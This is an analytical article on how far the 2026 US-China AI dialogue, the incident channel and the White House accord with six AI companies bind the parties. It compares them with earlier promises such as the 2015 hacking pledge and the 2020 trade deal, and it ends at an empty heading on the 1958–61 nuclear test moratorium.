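# Would a US-China statement on frontier AI safety, or self-policing by the major labs, change how AI commitments are kept?

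## What has been promised, and what keeping a promise means

Two sets of promises about artificial intelligence (AI) came out of Washington in late September 2026. On the night of 25 September, during a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a line of communication for AI incidents. Beijing published a matching account the next day. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's new name for AI. Five of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The sixth, Nvidia, designs the chips on which many such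 models run. The companies promised internal controls on their models, outside audits and supervision by their own boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Governments and companies have both made promises, but neither set includes a penalty for breaking them. Washington and Beijing named no consequence for a government that keeps quiet about an incident. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

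Rivalry also puts pressure on both governments and companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for Washington on relations with China, said in November that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Companies have a similar reason to watch their competitors, since a laboratory that holds a model back for another month of tests gives its rivals, including Chinese ones, an extra month. Promises made under such pressure tend to be conditional commitments, which bind only while others do the same or only in stated circumstances, and the condition need not appear in the text. If American companies hold back less because they expect Chinese companies not to hold back, a promise between the two governments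 might change what the companies do, but it might also have no effect.

### The forms a promise can take

The form of a promise determines who can complain about a breach and where. The table lists the forms for governments and then for companies, each from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who can complain of a breach | Where |
|---|---|---|
| *Governments* | | |
| An official's remark | Anyone who heard it, though the speaker can answer that the words meant something else | The press, the legislature at home |
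| A readout: one government's own account of a meeting, which the other side has not agreed to | The other government, and critics at home of the government that issued it | Diplomatic talks, the press, the legislature |
| A joint statement: one text that governments issue together | Each government, in words that the others approved | Diplomatic talks and international meetings, but no court |
| A treaty | Each party to it | Diplomatic talks and, if the parties have accepted its authority, an international court |
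| *Companies* | | |
| A public pledge | Journalists, customers, staff, officials | The press; a regulator or court only if the pledge misled customers or investors |
| A safety framework: a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards | The same people, who now have a written standard to hold against the conduct | The company's board, the press, the same regulators |
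| A contract | The other party to it | A court or an arbitrator |
| A legal duty | A regulator or prosecutor and, under some laws, the people harmed | The regulator's own proceedings, a court |

One day of diplomacy, 19 November, produced three of the four governmental forms. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and the two also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The three leaders issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews reported in *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). There was no joint text on AI. The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, published a readout in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a line that appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*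 (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

The limit on military AI came only from Bessent, on American television the next day. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained it. Bessent also gave two versions of the limit in that interview. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that people should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone's choice of target falls under the first version but perhaps not the second, which is narrower. A Chinese diplomat accused of a breach could say that Beijing never published either version.

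Remarks also conflict. Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He has also said, according to VOA, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he supports national rules but opposes international ones, but listeners have to infer that.

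The September promises on the dialogue and the incident channel are a little stronger. They consist of two readouts: the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and a Chinese readout from the State Council. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely except in their name for the technology. Two matching readouts are a stronger commitment than one because each government has published the undertaking under its own name, but a weaker commitment than a joint statement because neither government has approved the other's wording and each can reinterpret its own.

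Everything short of a treaty in this list is a political commitment, a promise between governments that is not legally binding, even if its wording is solemn. In the US, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and nothing that Washington and Beijing have announced on AI is a treaty. The two governments are preparing a more formal document outside AI, a memorandum of understanding between their militaries on preventing accidents. Beijing revealed it after Xi's September visit. In early December it was still unfinished, and progress had been slow amid differing views inside the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The delay is not necessarily a bad sign, because officials tend to fight over wording that they expect to have to live with, while they can make a remark on television without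 such a fight.

Of the forms a company's commitment can take, the accord is a public pledge. A safety framework is usually more detailed, but the company that wrote it can rewrite it. The accord will also lead to contracts, because the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor and the company could sue each other under such a contract, but people harmed by unsafe models ordinarily could not, because they would not be parties to it. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn their measures into law, but the administration is in no hurry to do so. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils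 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

A formal commitment can still require little. A treaty may oblige its parties only to consult each other, while a readout of a meeting may contain a date that anyone can check.

### Compliance and effect

People often confuse compliance with effect when they ask whether a promise "worked". Compliance is doing what the promise says. Effect is how much the promise changes conduct, compared with what would have happened without it. A company that promises only what it already does complies fully without changing its conduct.

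Suppose a company already sends eight of its ten models to outside testers before release. If it promises to send eight, it can keep its promise without changing anything. If it promises to send all ten and sends nine, it breaks its promise, but one more model gets tested than before. A scorecard of kept and broken promises would rank the first case above the second, even though only the second led to more testing.

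An observer can in principle tell whether a party kept its promise by looking at what it did. Judging whether the promise changed what the party did also requires an estimate of what it would have done anyway, which nobody can observe. The estimate is usually based on the party's own earlier conduct or on the conduct of similar parties that promised nothing. Both comparisons can mislead, because a frightening incident or a new law may change conduct in the same month as a promise, and because governments and companies most readily sign what they already meant to do.

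If neither army planned to let software launch a major operation by itself, both can keep Bessent's version of the Shenzhen military understanding for years without changing what they do, and its effect so far is probably close to zero. But plans change. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions, and that without clear limits commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. So the promise might restrain somebody later, when there is a real temptation to break it, even if it restrains nobody in 2026. That is a fair argument for making such promises early, but it assumes that they will still matter by then, and a remark in an interview is a poor way to make a promise last.

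Promises to talk show the problem most clearly, because the two sides can keep them just by meeting. After the leaders' Beijing summit in May, specialists on US-China science and technology writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were already weighing the uncertain potential of newly announced consultation channels. The September summit added more channels. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the steps important, because working groups could help to stop disputes from escalating. Both judgements can be right. An incident channel would make a difference through warnings that a government would otherwise have kept to itself, and the fact that a channel has opened is little indication of how many such warnings will be sent.

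### Four questions to put to any promise

The later sections cover whether each promise is precise, whether a breach can be detected, whether a breach has consequences for the party that made the promise, and whether anyone in that party's own country has to carry it out.

A promise is precise if two honest readers would agree on whether a given act breaks it. The incident channel does not yet meet this test because the White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The military understanding leaves two terms undefined. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Centrum.cz asks, for example, whether approval of a whole operation would be enough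 or a commander must confirm each strike. The companies' December undertakings vary in precision. Whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December is a matter of fact, but the "minimum internal standards" due by 31 January 2027, which the White House also announced, could mean almost anything until somebody publishes them.

A breach that nobody can see usually has no consequences for the party that commits it. In arms control, verification means that another party checks whether a promise is being kept, and the detection lag is the time between a breach and its discovery by the other party. The likely breach of the incident channel is a failure to warn, which the other government could notice only if it learned of the incident some other way. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China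 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not settle who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Under the accord, an outsider could learn that a company has an auditor, but the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

Breaking a promise can have consequences even when there is no formal penalty. The other government can stop sending its own warnings. Customers and employees can leave, and legislators who were content with a voluntary accord can change their minds. Whether these consequences are large enough to matter is an empirical question that the record of earlier promises can help answer.

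Commentators most often skip the question about home. A promise between presidents does nothing until some office has the task, the staff and a reason to carry it out. For the AI dialogue, that office is, oddly, the trade negotiators'. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the two countries' trade talks, as 秦 (2026) reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese United Daily News group (聯合新聞網). It helps that the people responsible for the dialogue are senior and meet often, but their main business is tariffs. Elsewhere in the administration, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes. For the companies,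 the equivalent is a named team and a board committee with a set date. The December meeting supplied the dates, though the companies only "will aim" to meet the one for the committee.

The answers to the four questions shouldn't be added up into a score, because some depend on others. If the wording is so vague that no conduct counts as a breach, there is nothing to detect, and if nobody can detect a breach, the penalty for being caught hardly matters. Implementation at home depends less on the rest. An engineer whose job is to run a safety test will often run it whether or not a foreign government or a journalist is watching, so a routine promise with a budget can achieve more than a grand one. None of the four questions measures a promise's effect, which requires comparing what the promiser does now with what it did before.

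### Dates, 2023 to December 2026

- **July 2023:** OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic form an industry body for AI, as Infosecurity Magazine reports on the 27th.
- **November 2024:** President Joe Biden and Xi agree that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands (Centrum.cz recalls the precedent).
- **14–15 May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, with few major new deals by the reckoning of the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026).
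- **25–26 September 2026:** Washington and Beijing announce the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent describes their understanding on military AI the next day.
- **27 November 2026:** the date that both governments had confirmed for the next round of the dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網.
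- **3 December 2026:** the White House and the accord's signatories set their first deadlines, for 31 December and 31 January 2027.

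## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They acknowledged that AI brings large opportunities and serious risks, but produced no joint statement, joint project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both signalled that they wanted to continue. More than two years then passed without another official round, as Xiao (2026), who helps to run a security research centre at Tsinghua University, noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Because the two governments had expressed interest without setting a date, there was little commitment to break,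 and neither had to explain why the talks lapsed.

At a meeting in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave anything up in return. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two governments negotiated over when and where to announce the policy, but neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping people in charge, so the statement was easy to comply with and probably had little effect at the time. However, a future leader who wanted to automate a launch decision would have to go back on it publicly.

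Brookings suggests that the nuclear statement might be a model for the outcome of the new dialogue. That could work for restraints that each government would choose on its own. It is less promising for safety tests that delay a commercial model, because the company loses customers in the meantime and its government may fear losing a technological lead. Each side would want to know that the other was accepting the same delays.

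The nuclear statement has also been hard to build on. Researchers at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao works, cite the secrecy around nuclear forces, the difficulty of verification and a lack of trust. They still think both countries have a strong incentive to explore cooperation.

Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced the agreement on 19 May, four days after the summit, in a short statement that gave no date or agenda for the talks. By July, officials were planning to meet in September to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by the race to build them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly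 set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

The incident channel came later and moved faster. Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the proposal the next day, when Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The White House announced the channel that Friday. The two sides had only five days to settle what counts as an incident, which may explain some of what is missing from the texts.

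### The September texts, clause by clause

The White House issued its fact sheet on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its contents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list of eight points, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh.

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September |
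|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
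| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such clause |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |
| Start date and contact office for the channel | None | None |
| Duties of AI developers | None | None |

The clearest disagreement is over the name. The White House said Xi had agreed with Trump to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that, when asked about this on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China respects the American side's choice of term. The spokesperson did not say that China would also use it, and the ministry's own list uses "AI" throughout. The word matters little, but the episode shows how weak a pair of readouts can be. Within a day the two governments had given different accounts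 of what their leaders agreed, and they had no shared text to settle the matter.

The term "super intelligence" could also affect the scope of the promise. The fact sheet uses it for "the applicable emerging technologies", which nobody has listed. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump explained the change by saying that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", which suggests that he was only renaming AI. But a later official could argue that the term covers only the most capable systems. Beijing would then treat an accident with ordinary software in a power grid as an incident, but Washington would not.

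The American wording was "by November" and the Chinese wording was "in November", so an October meeting would have complied with the first but not the second. China's commerce ministry gave a third version, "by the end of November", and 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had agreed only on the fourth quarter, which would leave room for December. None of the versions specifies who must attend an exchange or what it must produce.

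The same negotiators were much more exact about trade. Both governments said that each will cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and China's commerce ministry added that tariffs on about 90 per cent of those goods would fall to the standard rate that countries charge most trading partners. The ministry also described a new working group on agriculture, with a lead agency on each side and a first meeting due before the end of 2026. The two governments have bargained over tariffs for years and know what they want. They are vaguer about AI at least partly because neither has settled at home what it would ask of its own AI companies.

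An exact number can still mislead if only one side reports it. The White House announced that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of coal in 2027 and again in 2028. The Chinese commerce ministry's account of the same talks mentions coal imports in both years but gives no tonnage. If China buys five million tons, Washington can complain of a broken promise, and Beijing can answer that its own account contains no such figure.

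### Why the trade negotiators run the dialogue

According to the commerce ministry, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue and held its first exchange during the eighth round of trade consultations, which took place in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard wording for such meetings.

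The ministry gave no reason for putting AI risk under trade, but the most likely one is convenience. The two teams had met eight times since the previous year, they had staff and a meeting schedule, and their leaders could reach both presidents. A separate dialogue between science or defence officials would have needed new delegations and probably caused a quarrel over who should lead them. Regular contact between officials may also outlast good relations between the presidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*) that the emphasis on working-level engagement and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

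The AI dialogue now depends on how the trade talks go. The tariff truce, extended in September, runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the officials responsible for discussing AI accidents will be busy with tariffs, and one side may see an advantage in cancelling a meeting. Stanciuc reported that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the dialogue, which protects it from one dispute. However, new American chip rules drew Chinese protests three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

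In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that, besides the dialogue and the warning channel, he expected the two countries to share what they had learned about testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) both covered the speech. His remark is the clearest public sign that the dialogue might address what companies do before releasing a model. But he was only stating an expectation, and sharing practices would not require anyone to adopt them. In September the US president had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

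### Shenzhen and the week of mixed signals

Nine days after that speech, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reached the understanding on military AI that Bessent described on television the next day. In the same appearance, he said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and counted the understanding among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), a Reuters report. No written text from either side contains the understanding. Xi's line about human control, in the Chinese account that Global Times (2026) carried, can apply equally to weapons and chatbots.

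Beijing does not appear to have contradicted Bessent. This is slight evidence that it accepts his account, because in September the foreign ministry took only a day to correct the impression that China had adopted Trump's new word. But the spokesperson was answering a direct question then, and a government may leave a flattering description uncorrected without feeling bound by it.

The military understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement. Few people take part in a decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments already wanted humans to make that decision. "Major military actions" could include a missile strike, a cyberattack or the movements of a thousand drones, and software already helps with parts of such actions. Kitsch Liao, the Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without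 them, officials would struggle to decide which actions the understanding should cover.

It is also unclear who in Washington would carry out the agreement. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The command could apply a rule on human involvement, but nobody has announced that it will. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June, before Shenzhen, to preserve human accountability and judgment in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

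Trump made three statements on AI rules around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. In his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November, he rejected "globalist regulation" and opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", as ABP Live's *APEC Summit* reported. After the summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate" regulations "for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the White House on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi had agreed to put some "joint guardrails" in place. Frudd reports both of the later remarks and notes that the White House did not answer a request for comment on the agreement.

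If "globalist" means the United Nations or a world regulator, Trump's objection does not apply to a text agreed between the US and Chinese governments. But he did not list the guardrails, and his promise to allow nothing that would "control or stifle" the technology could rule out almost any of them. The military understanding is the only candidate an American official has publicly described.

### The November round, and Miami

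The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. No English or Chinese news report of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December, and there is no known result.

The lack of reports about a second round is weak evidence, but it makes a postponement seem somewhat more likely than a secret session. Chinese state media reported the September exchange on AI while the trade round was still going on, and a successful second round would have given both governments good news to announce before their leaders meet again. But the September exchange was part of a large trade negotiation with the press in attendance, and a technical meeting or video call in late November could have gone unnoticed.

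Even a missed meeting between officials would be hard to call a breach, although the date of the next exchange had looked the easiest of the September promises on AI to check. The Korea Times took the phrase about the next exchange to refer to the leaders' meeting in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so either government could say that they kept the promise there, eight days before the officials were due to meet.

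Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies at Trump's golf club near Miami. Decisions on the tariff cuts and the future of the truce appear to be on hold until then, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Neither government has announced an AI text for the meeting. Since Bessent and He are responsible for both trade and AI, trade could easily take up all the available time.

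### What the law makes of these promises

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Whether the two governments made one depends mainly on whether they meant to take on legal duties, and there is little sign that they did. They signed no common document, each published its own list under its own title, and neither list has any provision for ratification, disputes or withdrawal. Bessent's military understanding is not in writing, so it falls outside the convention's definition. These are political commitments that either government can drop without breaking the law, and the next American president will inherit no legal duty to honour them.

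Congress has some right to hear about such commitments. The Case-Zablocki Act, which governs the reporting of international agreements, originally covered only binding ones. Congress amended it in 2022 to require the State Department to also send lawmakers the texts of certain non-binding instruments every month. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. It also qualifies if the chair or senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee requests the text in writing, so the minority party can trigger the requirement.

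It is doubtful whether the September readouts qualify, because the Act concerns instruments and an administration could argue that a fact sheet only describes talks. A written request from a committee might at least reveal whether a fuller, unpublished text exists. A joint statement with specific undertakings on frontier AI would be much harder to leave out of the monthly report. However, the Act exempts non-binding instruments that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies conclude under their own authority. That exemption could cover the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries are negotiating, as well as any later text that turned the Shenzhen understanding into rules for commanders.

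### What a joint statement would have to contain

A full joint statement on frontier AI safety would need a single text approved by both governments. The text would have to use one name for the technology or say that two are acceptable. It would also have to define which models it covers and, for the channel, what counts as an incident. Each duty would need a date and an office responsible for it, and each government would need a way to detect and respond to the other's failure to meet its duties.

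The subject matter is easier to find. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A drafter in a hurry might put that as follows:

> The two sides will encourage developers of advanced AI to take appropriate measures to ensure safety before release.

Both governments could sign this clause quickly and keep it by giving a single speech. "Encourage" does not commit them to anything that anyone can observe, and the developer decides what is "appropriate". A developer could release a model without any tests and not break the clause, because only the governments have promised anything, and they have promised only to encourage.

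Here is a version that an outsider could check:

> From 1 March 2027, each side will publish a list of the AI models that companies based in its territory have released to the public and that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The list will state whether a laboratory independent of the company tested each model before release for its ability to help carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons, and will name that laboratory. Each side will add a model within 14 days of its release. The US Treasury and China's Ministry of Commerce will maintain the lists. If a side leaves out a model and does not correct its list within 14 days of a written query, the other side may suspend its own list.

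The dates and the threshold of 10^26 operations (the number of calculations used to train a model) are only illustrations. The clause is precise because two honest readers with a calendar and the list would nearly always agree on whether a government had kept it. Breaches are also fairly easy to detect, because public releases are visible to everyone. A journalist in Beijing or Washington could compare the models on sale with those on the list, so an obvious omission would be detected in a few weeks.

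The penalty is deliberately small. A government that can no longer see the other's list has some reason to repair the arrangement, whereas a threat of tariffs would tempt both sides to deny every breach. The clause also names the offices that must do the work. A stronger-sounding promise that each side "will require" tests would need a legal basis in the US that the companies' voluntary accord does not provide. The Treasury could instead compile a list by asking companies, and could record a company that refused to answer as having shown no evidence of a test.

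The checkable clause still has gaps. Only the developer knows for certain how much computing went into a model, so a company could keep a large model off the list by understating that amount. Models that a company uses only internally would never appear. A careless test would count the same as a thorough one, and a government could describe a friendly laboratory as independent. Closing these gaps would mean letting foreign inspectors see company records, which neither government is likely to accept while each regards the other's models as a threat.

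The clause might also have little effect if every large developer already sends its models to outside testers. It would have the most effect on a company that had been skipping the tests and did not want that published. Either government has a reason to resist the clause, since the first list could embarrass its own companies more than the other side's. Officials who need something to announce in Miami will find the vague clause much easier to agree on because it embarrasses nobody.

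## How past promises between rival powers were kept or broken

Governments have kept some promises that nobody could check, and have broken some that anyone could. Two of the five cases here are between the United States and China: a 2015 pledge on commercial hacking and a 2020 trade deal. The other three date from the Cold War and its end: a pause in nuclear tests, a withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons and a ban on biological weapons.

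### The hacking pledge of 2015

At a news conference in Washington on 25 September 2015, President Barack Obama said that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). President Xi Jinping made much the same promise. The two governments also agreed to give timely answers to each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity. A high-level dialogue would review those answers twice a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

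The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so whether a theft broke it depended on what the thief wanted the secrets for. It also depended on what the government knew. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of each of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted that. The thief's purpose and the government's knowledge are both hard to judge from outside. The American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups of suspected Chinese hackers, saw them take files on navigation technology that could have been equally useful to an army or a manufacturer. It also doubted that Beijing directed all the groups, which ranged from military units to contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

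In the best-known count of the hackers' activity, *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye identified 262 successful break-ins by the 72 groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that the monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. The pledge cannot explain the whole decline, which FireEye dated to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke. The figure dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspected that somebody might have arranged this to avoid embarrassing him.

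Washington had been taking stronger action against hacking throughout that period. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers, its first charges against foreign government personnel for crimes related to commercial cyber espionage. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers, and by September the press was reporting that his administration might use it against China. A week before the visit, he told American business leaders that the measures in preparation would put "significant strains on the bilateral relationship". At the news conference he left open the possibility of sanctions and said the question now was "are words followed by actions?"

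Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, credited the fall to the charges and to the embarrassment of a 2013 report in which his earlier company exposed a Chinese army unit, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*. FireEye also pointed to Xi's own reforms, which brought scattered military hackers under central control and cracked down on officials who used state resources for private ends. On this account, the pledge formalized a change already under way. It may have helped the change last, but the monthly counts are not enough to separate its effect from those of the other causes.

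The counts are also incomplete because FireEye could see only the networks of its customers and others it monitored. Its chart covers break-ins that were active in a given month, but victims often discover intruders late. A break-in from April 2016 that nobody had found by June would be missing, so the chart probably understates the last few months. It would also miss hackers who kept working but became more careful. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused, and it saw 13 groups break into companies in the US, Europe and Japan after the pledge.

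In June 2016, American security executives and government advisers still thought Beijing appeared to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). The official US view changed in December 2018, when Rosenstein accused two men of working with China's Ministry of State Security to break into firms that manage other companies' data, with alleged victims in at least a dozen countries (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). He called the activity a violation of the 2015 commitment, and Britain's foreign secretary said it also broke a similar promise to the UK, SecurityWeek reported. An indictment is an accusation, and Rosenstein could only hope the two men would one day appear in an American court. The indictment was a much milder penalty than the sanctions Beijing had risked in 2015.

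### The Phase One trade deal of 2020

The trade deal that Trump and China's vice premier, Liu He, signed on 15 January 2020 was far more exact. White & Case's *United States and China Sign "Phase One" Trade Agreement* notes that the deal was binding and that under it China "shall ensure" a stated volume of purchases during 2020 and 2021. China had to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over the two years than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion.

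China bought $288.8 billion of American exports over two years, or 57 per cent of what it had promised in the trade deal, according to The Wire China's *Bury the U.S.-China Trade Agreement* (2022). It had agreed to buy $200 billion more than the 2017 baseline, which was $302.4 billion over two years, but its purchases fell about $14 billion below that baseline. The count comes from Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American research institute, who followed the purchases from the start. FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal* reported that he also estimated American exports to China would have been 19 per cent higher without the trade war and the deal.

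The shortfall could be detected without spies because trade data showed very early in 2020 that China was behind on its purchases, Bown said in The Diplomat's *Chad Bown* (2022). He thought the target was "too aspirational" and unrealistic from the start, and suspected that somebody had chosen a round $200 billion for use in an election campaign. When the pandemic came, Beijing could still tell state-owned companies to buy soybeans, but it could not send tourists and students to America while borders were closed, and their spending counts as American exports of services.

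The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020) reproduces the US-China trade deal's procedure for complaints. The complaining government writes to a special office of the other government. If officials cannot settle the matter, it goes to deputy ministers, and then to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they also fail, the complaining side may suspend one of its own obligations or take some other proportionate measure. The accused side may not retaliate if it believes the measure was taken in good faith. If it believes otherwise, its remedy is to leave the deal.

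The procedure has no neutral judge at any stage, and complaints are confidential. The blog questioned what it added, since the Trump administration was already imposing tariffs whenever it disliked Chinese trade practices. There is now some reason to doubt that it added much. Washington opened a formal investigation into China's compliance only in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended, and did so under a domestic trade law. Baker Botts' *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* (2025) pointed out that the announcement did not mention the deal's own dispute procedure.

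The two governments disagree about whether there was a breach. *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), a notice from the American trade office, USTR, put the promised purchases at more than $535 billion, a higher total than Bown's, and the apparent shortfall at more than $217 billion. It also accused China of failing to carry out promises on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and financial services. China's commerce ministry answered in February 2026 that China had met its obligations despite the pandemic, according to People's Daily's *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally*. The ministry also said that Washington had violated the spirit of the deal by tightening export controls. That complaint has some merit, because China cannot count a product towards its purchases if American law forbids the sale. But export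 controls alone can hardly explain a gap of more than $200 billion.

The US Trade Representative said that tariffs might follow the investigation, and Beijing threatened "all necessary measures" in reply, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US it will respond if trade probe spurs new tariffs*. The two governments were thus still disputing a missed 2021 target five years later. Yet neither country added new tariffs on the other in 2020 or 2021, which Bown considered the deal's biggest payoff. In the 18 months before the deal, each had put new tariffs on more than half of its imports from the other, and the average tariff had reached roughly 20 per cent.

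The pattern may be repeating. On 6 November 2026, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, warned China about possible shortfalls in keeping its promises under the 2025 trade truce (Moroses, 2026, *Bessent, Greer Warn China Over Trade Truce Commitments*).

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

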